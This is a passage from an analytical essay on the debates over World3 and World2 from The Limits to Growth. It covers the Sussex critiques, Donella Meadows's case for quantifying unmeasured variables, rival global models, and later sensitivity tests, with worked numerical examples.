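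The objection matters even more for resource use, because depletion ends industrial growth in the standard run. In World3's table, resource use per head rises about fivefold, from 0.85 units to 4.4, when industrial output per head triples from 200 dollars to 600. The team had more than a cross-section to support this curve. *The Limits to Growth* shows steel use per head in different countries in 1968 and American steel and copper use since 1890, and the two sets of data follow a similar S-shaped path. But the time series covers only the United States, which industrialized with the technology of its day. A country that industrializes later can lay optical fiber where the United States laid copper cable. If latecomers need much less material for the same output, World3 uses up its resources too fast, and a corrected run would collapse later or perhaps for a different reason.

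In "A Response to Sussex" the modelers accused the group of "choosing to attack the straw man of perfection". They said society had to build the best models it could now and couldn't wait for perfect ones. That is a fair reply to a demand for more precise data, but it doesn't answer the objection about cross-sections, because perfect data on 100 countries in 1970 would still fit all three rows of the table above.

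This objection fits one of the five meanings of "arbitrary", that a curve's shape lacks support. The usual problem with World3's curves is that they extend to conditions nobody had observed. Here, some countries were already at 800 dollars a head, so the team had observed the conditions, but it had mostly not observed the same country before and after it reached that level.

### One number for all persistent pollution

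Pauline Marstrand and Craig Sinclair criticized World3's pollution index in *The pollution sub-system* (1973), their chapter of the Sussex book. They concluded that this part of the model did not improve anyone's understanding of pollution or its effects on the rest of the world. They argued that the model drew attention away from "urgent, and still soluble problems" by adding all pollutants together and assuming that the total behaves in some composite way.

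The modelers had evidence only on individual pollutants, which have little in common. Mercury builds up in fish, asbestos harms people mainly when they breathe it in, and radioactive isotopes decay at rates that range from seconds to billions of years. World3 does distinguish between pollution from industry and from farming, with a toxicity index of 10 for industrial materials and 1 for farm inputs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first applies to each unit of resources and the second to each dollar of farm inputs. The model then combines all pollution into one stock with one rate of decay.

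WorldDynamics gives that stock a half-life of 1.5 years at the 1970 level of pollution. The half-life gets longer as pollution increases, reaching about 2.1 years at the standard run's peak. A half-life this short is strange for a category that includes lead and mercury, which are elements and never break down, although they can end up buried in sediment where they do less harm. MacNeil notes that the two groups disagreed about how much persistent pollution the planet could absorb. No measurement could have settled this for the total, because the answer depends on which substances it contains.

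Using a single half-life for a mix of poisons can produce a wrong forecast. Suppose a country releases equal amounts of two poisons, one with a half-life of 1 year and the other with a half-life of 30 years, and then stops. After ten years about 40 percent of the total remains, nearly all of it the slow poison. A modeler who knows only the total, even from perfect data for those ten years, would estimate a half-life of 7.5 years and expect 6 percent to remain after 30 years. The true figure is 25 percent.

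The pollution index has two of the five faults: it combines unlike things in one variable, and it lacks a clear referent. Splitting the variable would help with both. A model with separate stocks for lead, DDT and carbon dioxide could give each its own sources, lifetime and effects, and people could compare each stock with measurements. The modelers defended lumping because it kept the model understandable, but that defense is weaker for pollution than for resources, because some materials can replace others, while less lead in the air doesn't make up for more mercury in fish.

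Sinclair went further in another chapter. MacNeil reads him as arguing that, without precise global data, people should treat pollution only as a local concern. This doesn't follow, because carbon dioxide spreads around the whole planet, and scientists had already been measuring it in the atmosphere continuously since 1958. As eoinaldo points out, *The Limits to Growth* predicted a concentration of 380 parts per million by 2000, and the recorded figure was 370. That forecast came from those measurements and calculations about the carbon cycle, not from World3's pollution index. Its success supports Marstrand and Sinclair's case against the index, but it also shows that the modelers were right to worry about global pollution.

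### Noticing harm and responding to it

In her postscript, Jahoda raised the objection that the Sussex authors cared about most. She argued that people notice when things are getting worse and respond through politics, social change, the economy and technology. World3 leaves out these "purposeful adaptive processes". She wrote that human action had produced major discontinuities in the past, while history offered no example of a sudden discontinuity in the world's physical attributes. She thought people's inventiveness in changing social arrangements had hazards but no limits. She also worried that a book predicting collapse might paralyze the decision-makers whose actions could prevent it.

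The history of London's air pollution supports her argument. The smog of December 1952 killed thousands of people, and four years later Parliament passed the Clean Air Act, which restricted smoke from homes and factories. A model of London that extended the trend in coal burning and left out politics would not have predicted these restrictions.

World3 includes some adaptation. When food runs short, investment shifts into farming, and families want fewer children as they get richer. The modelers also listed the technologies they had built in, including health care, birth control, and improvements in farming and resources. They left others, such as recycling and pollution control, out of the standard run because they didn't consider them proven or readily available to everyone. A user can switch these on, but only in a single step at a chosen date, so the model can't show people adopting them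 in response to intolerable pollution.

The Sussex authors disagreed with one another about how much the modelers had excluded. Sinclair wrote that MIT explicitly rejected the possibility that better social control could reduce the risk of disaster. In the same book, the political scientist Harvey Simmons wrote that the modelers were stressing the need for political solutions. Simmons seems closer to the truth, since *The Limits to Growth* recommended such a response to its readers, although World3 didn't simulate it.

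How much this matters can be put in a simple equation:

total pollution = output × pollution per unit of output

In their optimistic runs, the modelers cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter of the 1970 value. If output grows by 4 percent a year, it quadruples in 35 years, and pollution is then back where it started. A single cut can therefore only postpone the problem. But if pollution per unit falls every year as fast as output grows, total pollution never rises. Freeman reported that continuous technical progress across the whole model had "the effect of indefinitely postponing the catastrophes". The modelers replied that growth naturally becomes possible once one adds "exponential technologies". Both were right about the arithmetic, so the dispute was about how fast technology would improve and for how long, and neither group had a measurement of that for the world as a whole.

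The modelers also said that technology is "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed". Of these, delay matters most for Jahoda's objection. Suppose that a pollutant doubles every 15 years, becomes disastrous at a level of 100, and now stands at 25. If society notices the harm at 50, 15 years from now, and needs 20 more years to respond, the level will have reached 126 by then. If it starts now, the level will be 63 when the response takes effect. Society adapts in both cases, but only the earlier response takes effect before the level becomes disastrous.

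Hecox thought that the critics had never explained why they ignored this lag between a problem and its recognition. His criticism is a good one, because some problems are much harder to recognize than London's smog, which was visible, killed people within days, and could be reduced by laws in the city that suffered from it. Carbon dioxide is invisible and does much of its harm decades later, often in other countries, and its concentration has kept rising in the half century since *The Limits to Growth* warned about it. Jahoda's historical argument is also weak, because humanity had never come close to a global physical limit before, so we would not expect to find sudden physical breaks at that scale in the past. Smaller ones do happen. The Peruvian anchovy fishery, then the largest in the world, collapsed in 1972, while the Sussex group was at work.

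The objection fits none of the five meanings of "arbitrary", since it concerns a feedback loop that World3 lacks rather than a number or curve it contains. Adding the loop would make some of the other problems worse. The Sussex group also wanted better evidence for World3's existing curves, but modeling a society that notices harm would require new curves with almost no evidence behind them. These would link pollution and hunger to public alarm, political will and the speed of institutions, which are soft variables with even less data than the pollution index.

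### Later readings of the critique

The geographer David Harvey wrote in 1974 that the difference between the MIT model and the Sussex version came largely from the MIT group's pessimism and the Sussex group's optimism. Two years later Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, placed MIT among the "convinced neo-Malthusians" and Sussex among the "technology and growth enthusiasts". MacNeil rejects the neo-Malthusian label. Bill Behrens, one of the MIT modelers, remembered his whole team as optimists who thought they were writing a prescription.

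Kahn's label for Sussex is also too simple. Adrian Smith and Adrian Ely, who now work at SPRU, return to the dispute in *From Limits to Growth to Post-growth* (2025) and stress global justice. As MacNeil summarizes them, the Sussex group and Argentina's Bariloche Foundation, which built its own world model, both criticized *The Limits to Growth* for neglecting the inequality between rich and poor countries. For poor countries, industry was a way out of poverty. Smith and Ely argue that the rise of neoliberalism later dashed these hopes for justice, and that only the hope that technology could separate economic growth from environmental damage survived in policy. They admit that their predecessors' optimism about technology "has not aged well". *Rethinking innovation for changing worlds*, the Institute of Development Studies' announcement of an earlier lecture by Smith and Ely, describes the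 1973 group as arguing that innovation would serve people and the planet only after radical political and social change.

MacNeil is more critical. He argues that the Sussex group made a "fetish" of precise data when judging MIT's model, then dropped that standard for its own assumptions about technical progress. He calls the result "toxic positivity", a norm under which people who raise concerns are told to look on the bright side, and believes that research on innovation inherited it. He openly sympathizes with the idea of an economy without growth, but his evidence for the double standard is good. The Sussex authors had no data on how fast technology would overcome future limits, and their forecast about fusion was a guess, much like the ones they criticized. They also conceded that some of their changes to the model might be "over-optimistic".

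Still, the charge does little to weaken the objections about tables. One critic's expectation of fusion power by 2003 doesn't make a half-life of 1.5 years for lead more plausible. MacNeil seems to accept this, since he calls the Sussex authors "justifiably critical" of MIT's numbers. "Precision" is also the wrong word for what they wanted in the cases above, because a more exact pollution index would still mix lead with pesticides, and more exact birth rates for 1970 would still not show what happens when a rich country becomes poor.

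Some of MacNeil's own criticisms of the model need correction. He faults *The Limits to Growth* for leaving out birth rates by age group, differences between regions, and migration. World3 does divide people into four age groups, and migration can't directly change the world total, although the lack of regions is a real gap. He also describes Nordhaus's 1973 article as a response to *The Limits to Growth*, but its main target was World2.

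His charge does much more damage to Sussex's conclusions about the future. Pavitt wrote that there would be no crisis of the kind the models described if historical trends in social, political and technical change continued. This assumes that the trends will continue under conditions that have never occurred, which is what Sussex had objected to in World3's curves. Cole and Curnow's rule that a relationship without firm evidence must be arbitrary would also apply to this assumption. The Sussex chapters give good reasons to distrust the collapse World3 projected, but they don't show that a collapse is unlikely.

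## The modelers' case for quantifying what is not measured, 1972 to 1982

*The Limits to Growth*'s main author, Donella Meadows, agreed with the Sussex group that many of World3's relationships lacked firm evidence, but she thought leaving them out would be worse. *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) printed a long statement of her view, alongside answers to similar questions from people who worked on six rival global models. The book grew out of a conference at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute near Vienna.

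One question was what modelers should do about parts of a system that they know to be important but have no data on. Her main argument has three steps:

1. A model that leaves out a variable treats its effect as zero.
2. For an important variable, zero is often the one value that people know to be wrong.
3. So an informed guess is better than leaving the variable out.

She said the same about physical limits and politics. The argument works well for World3's curve relating pollution to life expectancy. Without that curve, people in the model would live just as long at a hundred times the pollution of 1970. Hardly anybody believes that, even if they doubt the curve's figure of an 80 percent loss in life expectancy.

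### What omission assumes

The first step in the argument is the weakest, because leaving out a variable doesn't always amount to assuming that it has no effect. If a modeler takes farm yields from past records and leaves out how well farmers look after their soil, the records still reflect that care, so the model assumes that soil care will stay the same. The group that answered for Argentina's Bariloche model wrote that anyone who predicts with a model has to assume that the variables outside it stay constant, are irrelevant, or vary in ways that don't matter. That assumption is often safe over five years, but it is a poor one for pollution over the two centuries that World3 covers.

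A modeler can leave a variable out without assuming that it has no effect, as World3's treatment of prices shows. Like Forrester in World2, World3's modelers left out prices but kept their effect by linking scarcity directly to people's response. They admitted that this assumed accurate price signals with no significant delay, and said that the real economy would be less stable than World3 if that assumption was wrong.

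Meadows recommended running a model with high, low and intermediate estimates of physical limits instead of a single guess. She suggested getting the extremes from known optimists and pessimists, such as the Hudson Institute and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Onno Rademaker, a Dutch researcher who had studied World3 critically, proposed "flags" as another alternative. The program would print a warning whenever the simulation reached conditions under which a missing mechanism might start to matter, and the user would then study that situation by other means.

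### When a guess is worse than nothing

Including a guessed effect in a model is more accurate than omitting the effect only if the guess has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect. Suppose some level of pollution shortens lives by 10 percent. A model without the effect is off by 10 percentage points. A guess of 5 or 15 percent is off by only 5 points, but a guess of 30 percent is off by 20, even though it has the right order of magnitude.

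A guess can also look more certain than it is once it is in a program, because a value of 0.85 looks the same whether it came from a census or a sketch, and the output is a smooth line either way. Rademaker agreed with Meadows that almost any educated conjecture is better than ignoring a mechanism, but he objected to hiding the conjecture in a program and then acting as if the uncertainty had gone. He accepted guesses if modelers couldn't avoid them, admitted to them, and did all they could to limit the harm the guesses might do.

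Feedback makes the problem worse. Meadows argued that in models like World3, a feedback loop with the right structure is often enough to reproduce the system's general tendencies, even if its numbers are somewhat inaccurate. A simple invented case shows how this can fail. A country's grain store is 10 million tons above its target. Each year the government corrects the store by a fixed share of the surplus it had a year earlier:

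next surplus = current surplus − share × previous year's surplus

| Year | Link left out | Share of 20% | Share of 120% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | −14 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.4 | −11.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.3 | 19.1 |

If the true share is 20 percent, the surplus shrinks smoothly. A model without the link wrongly shows a constant surplus. A model with the right loop but a guessed share of 120 percent wrongly produces growing swings between glut and shortage. In this example, the store swings at any share above 25 percent, and the swings grow above 100 percent. So a rough number is good enough only if it falls on the same side of these thresholds as the true share, and the modeler has to check that it does.

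Meadows gave two more reasons for including guesses, and these hold up better. A precisely stated guess gives other people something to disprove, and the modeler can vary the number to find out whether better knowledge of it would be worth the trouble. Both reasons support using guesses in research models more strongly than in models used to advise governments. Meadows considered research by far the most important use of computer models, because people still understood social systems so badly.

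### What people know without statistics

The system dynamicists also argued that statistics are not the only evidence. Their method came from studies of companies. As Hecox explains, managers could describe how their organization worked but couldn't foresee how it would behave over time. The modeler therefore took the relationships from the managers and used a computer to work out the consequences. Meadows wrote that her group used comparisons between countries, historical series, anecdotes and direct observation of people making decisions. Its only rule was to use them "skeptically, intelligently, and carefully".

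The group made little use of formal statistics, and she had a fair reason. A global model is meant to explore conditions very unlike those in the records, so a curve fitted to the records reveals little about those conditions. Significance tests have a related weakness, since they measure how well the available data establish an effect. If a variable hardly changed over the recorded period, even a large effect can fail the test.

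But working knowledge also doesn't cover conditions that nobody has experienced. A factory manager who has seen sales fall before knows roughly how quickly she lays people off, whereas nobody has experienced a world with 50 times the pollution of 1970. Meadows advised modelers to listen to their clients, who often understand the system quite well, but she suspected that little of this advice applied to global models, because hardly anyone is responsible for the long-term future of the world. Much of the working knowledge in World3 therefore had to come from the modelers themselves.

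She wanted models to cover even softer things, such as freedom, fairness and the dignity of work. People disagree about fine distinctions, she wrote, but everyone can recognize the extremes. The extremes may be enough to establish which way a curve slopes and perhaps where it ends. But the pollution curve also needs nine points in between, and no one can work out from the extremes where it should bend.

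### Tendencies, dates and advice

The other defense was that World3 shows behavior modes rather than dates. Meadows based it on a distinction she took from the political scientist Karl Deutsch. In the short term, buildings under construction, contracts, stocks of goods and other results of past decisions largely determine what happens, so people could in theory predict it but can hardly change it. In the long term, new policies can change the outcome so much that it can't be predicted. For the world economy, she thought the short term probably ended within five years and the long term began after perhaps twenty. A global model could therefore only describe how the world would tend to behave under a given set of policies.

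Growth in World3 tends to exceed what the planet can sustain because of three assumptions. Population and capital keep growing until physical limits press hard on them. Shortages and pollution restrain growth more strongly as the limits get closer. These restraints take effect late, partly because pollution and population change slowly and partly because society takes time to notice and respond. The excess growth may damage the land and resources that everyone depends on.

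No particular number appears in these three assumptions, so showing that one table is wrong doesn't refute them. Meadows called a parameter sensitive only if changing it changed the policy advice, so a parameter change that moved world population in 2000 by 25 percent could count as unimportant. This is a reasonable standard for a model of tendencies, but the grain example shows that the tendency itself can depend on a number. Later researchers tested whether this is true of World3.

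The defense also limits what the modelers can claim, and they sometimes claimed more. *The Limits to Growth* stated as a certainty that growth would end within a century. It also reported that a set of stabilizing policies brought the simulated world to a lasting equilibrium if they started in 1975, but came too late if they started in 2000. That claim about timing depends on the size of the resource stock, the length of the delays and the shape of the tables. According to a newspaper report that Hecox quotes, by July 1971 the team could join the Club of Rome in urgently warning decision-makers, up to heads of state, about their current policies. The full technical report came out three years later.

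Forrester went further in an article based on his October 1970 testimony to a US House subcommittee on urban growth. He argued that the human mind is poorly suited to working out how social systems behave, and asked why governments didn't test new laws on computer models first, as engineers do before they send a spacecraft to the moon. The comparison makes the social models look more reliable than they were, because engineers had measured the forces that act on a spacecraft. His own work on cities had led him to conclude that nearly every measure that relieved an urban problem in the short run made things worse in the long run, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a model that is supposed to show only general tendencies.

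One argument that Meadows and colleagues list from the modelers' debates is that politicians decide every day using ideas in their heads that are even worse than a computer model. This is a good reason to consult World3 along with other evidence, but it doesn't justify the word "certainly".

Meadows believed that the team had captured the world's basic tendencies correctly, but she made an exception for the parts of the unstable runs that enter collapse, including the best-known part of the standard run. She wrote that the team's knowledge was "almost certainly insufficient" to represent how the world would respond to a complete reversal of historic trends. She therefore stood by the claim that the world was likely to overshoot its limits, but not by the simulated path of the decline that followed.

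### What the team documented in 1974

The technical report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World* (1974), sets out World3's equations and tables and explains many of the choices behind them. For the physical limits, the team chose values that it described as intermediate between extreme ecological and extreme technological views. For example, it set the maximum harvest at 6,000 kilograms per hectare a year, three times the 1970 average, and assumed that nature could make persistent pollution harmless at up to 25 times the 1970 rate. A midpoint between two camps is a sensible starting value, but it isn't a measurement, and it shifts if one camp exaggerates more. Meadows later wrote that such figures had to be "fairly uninformed estimates" because no one knew how much the planet could carry.

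The report is more informative about technology. It describes technologies that the team built into World3, technologies that users could switch on, and discoveries that the team left out because nobody could yet imagine them. Leaving these out was sensible, since there was nothing to base a guess on, but it is the kind of omission that Meadows argued against.

The team also tried a second way of introducing technologies into the model. In *The Limits to Growth*, technologies start on a chosen date, at no cost and with no delay. In the alternative runs, they start when the need is great enough, such as when resource costs pass a certain level, and they take time and capital to develop. Meadows reports much better results with the first method, so the book's assumptions were more favorable to technology in this respect.

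Some of the documented choices came from trial and error. Meadows wasn't sure how finely to divide the population by age, so she built versions with 1, 4, 15 and 65 age groups and found that four were enough. Other differences between sectors were less deliberate. The team gave each of the five sectors to one or two senior researchers, and she admitted that the sectors developed unevenly because the people working on them had different interests, talents and knowledge.

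Readers can see from a model's documentation which numbers are guesses and why the modelers chose them, but those numbers are still not measurements. Meadows thought a global model's documentation should be clear to experts and laypeople, easy to get, and timely. She wrote that no global model, including her own, had met all three conditions, and she called the situation "a disgrace". World3's most obvious failure was that its documentation came late.

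### From known constants to "pure guesses"

When asked how far she trusted World3, Meadows said she had great confidence in its basic conclusion, that the world's economy and population were unstable, and relatively great confidence in most of its feedback loops. Her confidence in the numbers was mixed. Some were well-known physical or biological constants, others were social statistics that were likely to change, and the rest were "pure guesses that are perhaps only of the right order of magnitude".

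She also named three structural assumptions that she found dubious and that affected the results enough to worry her. All three concern the economy, where World3's data looked comparatively good. Their importance is easier to see with a formula for the growth of industrial capital:

growth rate = share of output invested ÷ capital needed per dollar of yearly output − 1 ÷ lifetime of capital

World3 uses 3 dollars of capital per dollar of output and a capital lifetime of 14 years. If industry reinvests 30 percent of its output and no capital goes into obtaining resources, capital grows by 2.9 percent a year (0.30 ÷ 3 − 1 ÷ 14).

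Her first doubt was about the fixed ratio of 3 to 1, which means each new factory adds as much output as the one before. If returns diminish and the ratio rises to 4, growth falls to 0.4 percent a year without any shortage or pollution. Growth might then slow by itself before it reaches a physical limit, unless technical progress offsets the diminishing returns.

She also doubted the rule that investment receives only the output left over after consumption, farming and services. If a food shortage makes farming take another 15 percent of output, all of it comes out of investment, which drops from 30 to 15 percent. Capital then shrinks by 2.1 percent a year, so the rule helps to turn a food shortage into an industrial decline. A real government might ration consumer goods instead.

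Her remaining doubt was about labor, which has little effect on output in World3, so extra workers can't do much to replace missing machines. Freeman, one of her critics, had already mentioned a standard formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in the Sussex book. It includes both labor and diminishing returns to capital, so it covers two of her three doubts. Better pollution data would not have resolved any of the three.

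### How rival modelers handled missing data

The rival modelers had the same problem and dealt with it in different ways, as their answers to Meadows and colleagues show:

| Model | Where it came from | What they did about missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mesarovic-Pestel | Club of Rome project with a team in Cleveland, Ohio | Let users try out different decisions and policies |
| Bariloche | Argentina | Recommended expert judgment, tested over a range of assumptions |
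| MOIRA | Netherlands | Dropped some links, including some in ecology |
| SARU | British Department of the Environment | Preferred to avoid areas of profound ignorance, except in experiments |
| FUGI | Japan | Left out qualitative variables and physical limits |
| UN model | Brandeis University | Used comparisons between countries to estimate changes over time, and admitted the weakness |

The Bariloche group came closest to Meadows's position, pointing out that every society has to make decisions about these poorly understood factors, with or without a model. The SARU group disagreed with her most directly. They thought it better to use limited data than to guess, and noted that many modelers had left out the causes of fertility because nobody understood them well enough.

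FUGI is the best example for her side. Its builders said that they left out physical limits because they lacked reliable data, and that they didn't underestimate the importance of those limits. But a model of the world economy without physical limits can never run into one, so the omission decides in advance how the model answers a question about limits.

Everyone at the conference agreed that people can't predict social systems the way they predict eclipses, but that inexact, qualitative understanding can still be useful. This is the modest form of the behavior-mode defense. Participants disagreed about what to do when data were missing, and the editors summed up the two positions as "Guess" and "Leave it out". The editors suspected that every model contained plenty of guesses and omissions.

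Some of the pressure to leave out unmeasured variables came from colleagues. Participants complained that economists, among others, dismissed anything without numbers as unscientific. Sam Cole, one of the editors of the Sussex book, now wrote of a need "to get away from an obsession with data". He thought modelers had retreated from the ambitions of the early models partly to avoid criticism. He also suggested that they use "quasi-data" to show which unmeasured variables might be important enough to measure, much as Meadows had argued. But he still asked whether modelers had adjusted their parameters until the results matched what they already expected.

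### Tests for building confidence

Meadows wasn't much impressed when a model matched history, because modelers can achieve this fairly easily. She considered validity purely subjective and wrote that a sufficiently dishonest or unintelligent tester could "prove" any model valid. In 1980 Jay Forrester and Peter Senge, also at MIT, published a paper that tried to make validation more rigorous. They held that no single test can validate a system dynamics model, and that people should gain confidence in it gradually as it passes more tests. They proposed tests of a model's structure, its behavior and the policies that people draw from it.

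The structural tests can be done at a desk. The units have to agree on both sides of every equation, and each parameter has to correspond to something real. World3's half-life of 1.5 years for all persistent pollution does badly on the second of these tests, because the mixture it describes has no single half-life. The equations also have to make sense under extreme conditions. With no food, World3's life expectancy falls to zero, as it should, but its death-rate tables stop at a life expectancy of 20 years, so the model omits the extra deaths below that level. Another test is whether the model includes everything that matters for its purpose. Jahoda's objection about people who notice harm and respond falls under this test.

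To test a model's behavior, Forrester and Senge asked whether it reproduces past patterns, whether any strange result points to a mistake, and whether the same structure fits other systems of the same kind. A model of one city, for example, should fit other cities once the modeler changes the parameters. Modelers can't apply that last test to World3 because there is only one world economy.

The policy tests are the hardest to apply on this scale. One is to see whether the real system improves after people follow the model's advice. For World3, that would take decades and the cooperation of most governments. Another is to check whether the advice changes when the uncertain parameters change, but anyone with the program and a computer can run that test.

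Meadows thought modelers were not the best people to test their own models. She recommended that sponsors have every model fully documented and then give it "to its strongest ideological enemies for testing". By her account, critics such as the Sussex group had probably tested World3 more rigorously than her own team had. She considered most of their tests meaningless and did not change her conclusions, but the tests revealed features of the model that her team hadn't fully understood. Critics also had a stronger motive than the modelers to look for combinations of guesses under which World3 would not produce a collapse.

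## Whether collapse depends on the guessed values, 1972 to 2021

The first people to find such combinations were working on World2, whose equations were already public. In August 1972 Boyd reported in *Science* on a version of World2 in which he had made technology a separate variable. The same month Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries described in *Nature* a version with an added social feedback, in which people respond as conditions get worse. Both versions could avoid collapse. Hecox cites the *Nature* paper as a case in which critics replaced some of the modelers' assumptions with "equally plausible" ones and reached quite different conclusions. He adds that its result was widely reported as a flaw in the MIT models.

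Both papers tested structural sensitivity, which is how far a model's results change when somebody adds, removes or rewrites equations. Technology can make a large difference in such a test because the arithmetic of depletion has a threshold. Take an invented case in which output grows by 2 percent a year, the resource stock would last 400 years at the starting rate of use, and inventions steadily reduce the resources needed per unit of output:

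| Yearly fall in resources needed per unit of output | How long the stock lasts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 110 years |
| 1% | 161 years |
| 1.75% | 277 years |
| 2.25% | Forever |

In the last row total use shrinks by 0.25 percent a year, and all future use adds up to exactly the stock (1/400 ÷ 0.0025 = 1). If total use instead grew by 0.25 percent a year, a difference of only half a percentage point, the stock would run out in 277 years. Without a measured rate, an optimist and a pessimist could each pick a reasonable one and get opposite results.

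Boyd had no better evidence about future technology than Forrester did, so the reruns show that World2 couldn't settle the question, not that the optimists were right. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Allen (1975) examined two modified versions of the world model and concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated its value for making policy, which is about as much as anyone can conclude from tests of this kind.

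### Steady progress and a divided world

Cole and Curnow of the Sussex group ran further tests, some of them on World3. In one set of runs they let resources and pollution control improve steadily, which postponed the collapse indefinitely, for the same reason as in the last row of the table. The modelers' reply about "exponential technologies" is true, but a model that allows only one-time improvements also depends on an assumption about technology.

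Cole and Curnow also divided the world into rich and poor countries, which gave inconsistent results, according to eoinaldo. Some inconsistency is almost unavoidable with curves like World3's. In World3, the food factor in life expectancy is 1 at a subsistence ration, 1.2 at twice that and 1.4 at five times that. Suppose three quarters of humanity live on the subsistence ration and the other quarter eat five times as much. The average person then has twice the subsistence ration, so World3 uses a factor of 1.2. But the average of the two groups' factors is 1.1 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.4), so dividing the population lowers a life expectancy of 56 years to about 51, even though the total amount of food is the same.

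The split therefore changes the answer even if the food curve is accurate, so better data on the world average wouldn't help. This is a good reason to distrust World3's dates and levels, but weaker evidence against the collapse itself, because a divided world can also use up its resources.

### Starting in 1850 and running backward

Another of the Sussex runs began in 1850 instead of 1900, and the simulated world collapsed in 1970. eoinaldo takes this as proof that the model is inconsistent, since no collapse happened. How much it proves depends on the run's starting values. The equations of World2 don't depend on the calendar year, so a run that starts with the figures for 1900 but labels the year 1850 produces the same curves 50 years earlier. Such a run would move a collapse from the early 21st century to around 1970 without testing the model.

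A real test would start the model with the population, capital and resources of 1850, when the world had about 1.2 billion people. If the simulated population grew by 1.3 percent a year, it would reach the 1900 figure of 1.6 billion in 1872, and everything that followed would come about 28 years too early. The model would pass only if its curves produced slower growth in the poorer world of 1850 without anyone adjusting them.

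eoinaldo credits Kevin Kelly with a similar objection, that World3 predicts a collapse about a century later if it starts in 1600 or 1800. Donella Meadows conceded that the model couldn't carry the world from the Industrial Revolution to whatever comes after the present system. A model of one period doesn't have to fit every other period. But the standard run extends to 2100, through conditions that differ from those of 1900 to 1970 at least as much as the conditions of 1850 did.

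The best-known dispute is about running the models backward. Cole and Curnow started from recent values and had the computer undo each year's flows to calculate earlier values. They reported in *Nature* that both World2 and World3 were highly sensitive when run this way and produced some unrealistic histories. eoinaldo concludes that the parameters were unstable.

That conclusion doesn't hold for anything that decays. For example, a cup of coffee might lose half of its heat above room temperature every 20 minutes. If someone measures its temperature at noon, four hours after pouring it, and is off by a tenth of a degree, calculating back to eight o'clock doubles that error 12 times, to about 410 degrees. The error grows this large even though the law of cooling is correct, because by noon the coffee has lost almost all trace of its starting temperature.

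World3's persistent pollution has a half-life of 1.5 years at the 1970 level. Running the model back from 1970 to 1900 covers about 47 half-lives, which multiplies an error by roughly 110 trillion. An error of 1 in the twelfth decimal place of the 1970 pollution index would grow to about 110 in 1900, more than the whole range of the model's curve for life expectancy. Delays also magnify errors, but less. With the 20-year delay between health spending and its effect, an error of one dollar in 1970 becomes 33 dollars in 1900. Even a perfectly accurate model with these features would produce absurd histories when run backward. Meadows thought most of her critics' tests were meaningless, and she had a strong case against this one.

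The defense doesn't cover the whole model. Nonrenewable resources in World3 don't decay, so a backward run only has to add back what people used, and an error in the 1970 stock stays the same size. Industrial capital grows as time runs forward, so errors in it tend to shrink when time runs backward. If someone had held pollution to its historical path and the model had still given an impossible figure for capital in 1900, the modelers would have had to explain it. A forward run from real 1850 values would test much the same thing without magnifying errors in the decaying stocks.

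### Three changes of 10 percent

Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) tested World3 itself, with much smaller changes. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) describes the 1976 tests. Vermeulen and de Jongh first changed each parameter separately by a small percentage and compared the effects on the main variables (one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis). They then changed several of the most sensitive parameters together by 10 percent (joint sensitivity analysis).

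Vermeulen and de Jongh reported that changing three industrial parameters together in 1975, each by 10 percent, was enough to avert the population collapse. They raised the capital needed per dollar of output, raised the share of output that goes to consumption, and shortened the lifetime of capital.

The formula for capital growth, which subtracts yearly wear from yearly investment, shows why such small changes matter so much. World3 allots 43 percent of industrial output to consumption. If farming and services take another 27 percent and obtaining resources takes none, 30 percent is left to invest. The changes then have these effects:

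| Change | Yearly growth of industrial capital |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| Capital needed per dollar of output up 10% | 1.9% |
| Consumption share up 10% | 1.4% |
| Lifetime of capital down 10% | 2.1% |
| All three together | −0.1% |
| All three in the opposite direction | 6.2% |

Growth is so sensitive because it is the small difference between two larger quantities. Each year new investment adds 10 percent to the capital stock and wear removes about 7 percent, leaving growth of about 3 percent. A modest error in either figure is therefore a large error relative to growth, and errors in both can add up.

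The table also shows how testing one change at a time can mislead. None of the three changes stops growth alone, so someone who tried them separately might conclude that growth was safe from errors of 10 percent. Here the combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects, but in other cases the effect of one input can depend on the value of another. Suppose resources would end growth after 80 years and pollution would end it after 100. Doubling the resource limit to 160 years gains only 20 years, because pollution then ends growth. Doubling only the pollution limit gains nothing. Doubling both gains 80 years, 60 more than the separate tests would suggest. Similarly, when the Meadows team doubled resources in one of its own runs, pollution ended growth.

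Vermeulen and de Jongh also combined the industrial changes with a 10 percent shorter reproductive lifetime and a 10 percent larger desired family size. In World3 a shorter reproductive lifetime raises yearly births, because women have the same number of children in fewer years. If families have the number of children they want, the two changes together raise yearly births by 22 percent (1.1 ÷ 0.9). The reverse changes lower them by 18 percent.

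These results look bad for World3, but measurement error is an unlikely explanation for them. If all three industrial figures had been wrong by 10 percent since 1900, and nothing else had compensated, the simulated capital stock of 1970 would have been about an eighth of its proper size, and the comparison with history would have exposed the error. The test is better evidence about the future, because it shows that the standard run depends on three economic ratios staying almost exactly constant from 1975 until the collapse, which there was little reason to expect.

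The same test also supports the modelers' claim that slower industrial growth prevents a collapse, but it undermines their claim that only drastic action can slow growth enough. Heath and colleagues note that *The Limits to Growth* had avoided collapse by limiting families to two children and setting investment equal to depreciation, which they call a drastic change. The three changes of 10 percent bring investment and depreciation almost into balance without any such policy.

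People disagreed about what counts as sensitive. In *Sensitivity Analysis in System Dynamics*, Tank-Nielsen treats how to judge sensitivity and who should judge it as central questions. The three industrial ratios are sensitive even by Meadows's standard, which is whether the policy advice changes, because no policy is needed to stop industrial growth if it has already stopped.

Austin and Cottler (1977) argued that a model that reacts strongly to small changes in its inputs gives results of "little practical interest". According to Heath and colleagues, they also asked whether people could change the sensitive parameters in the real world to relieve its problems. A sensitive parameter is a weakness if nobody knows its value, but it can be useful if governments can influence it. Heath and colleagues list the result among the tests of World3, but the paper's title refers to the Forrester world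 model, so the result probably concerns World2.

### Where the growth and decline come from

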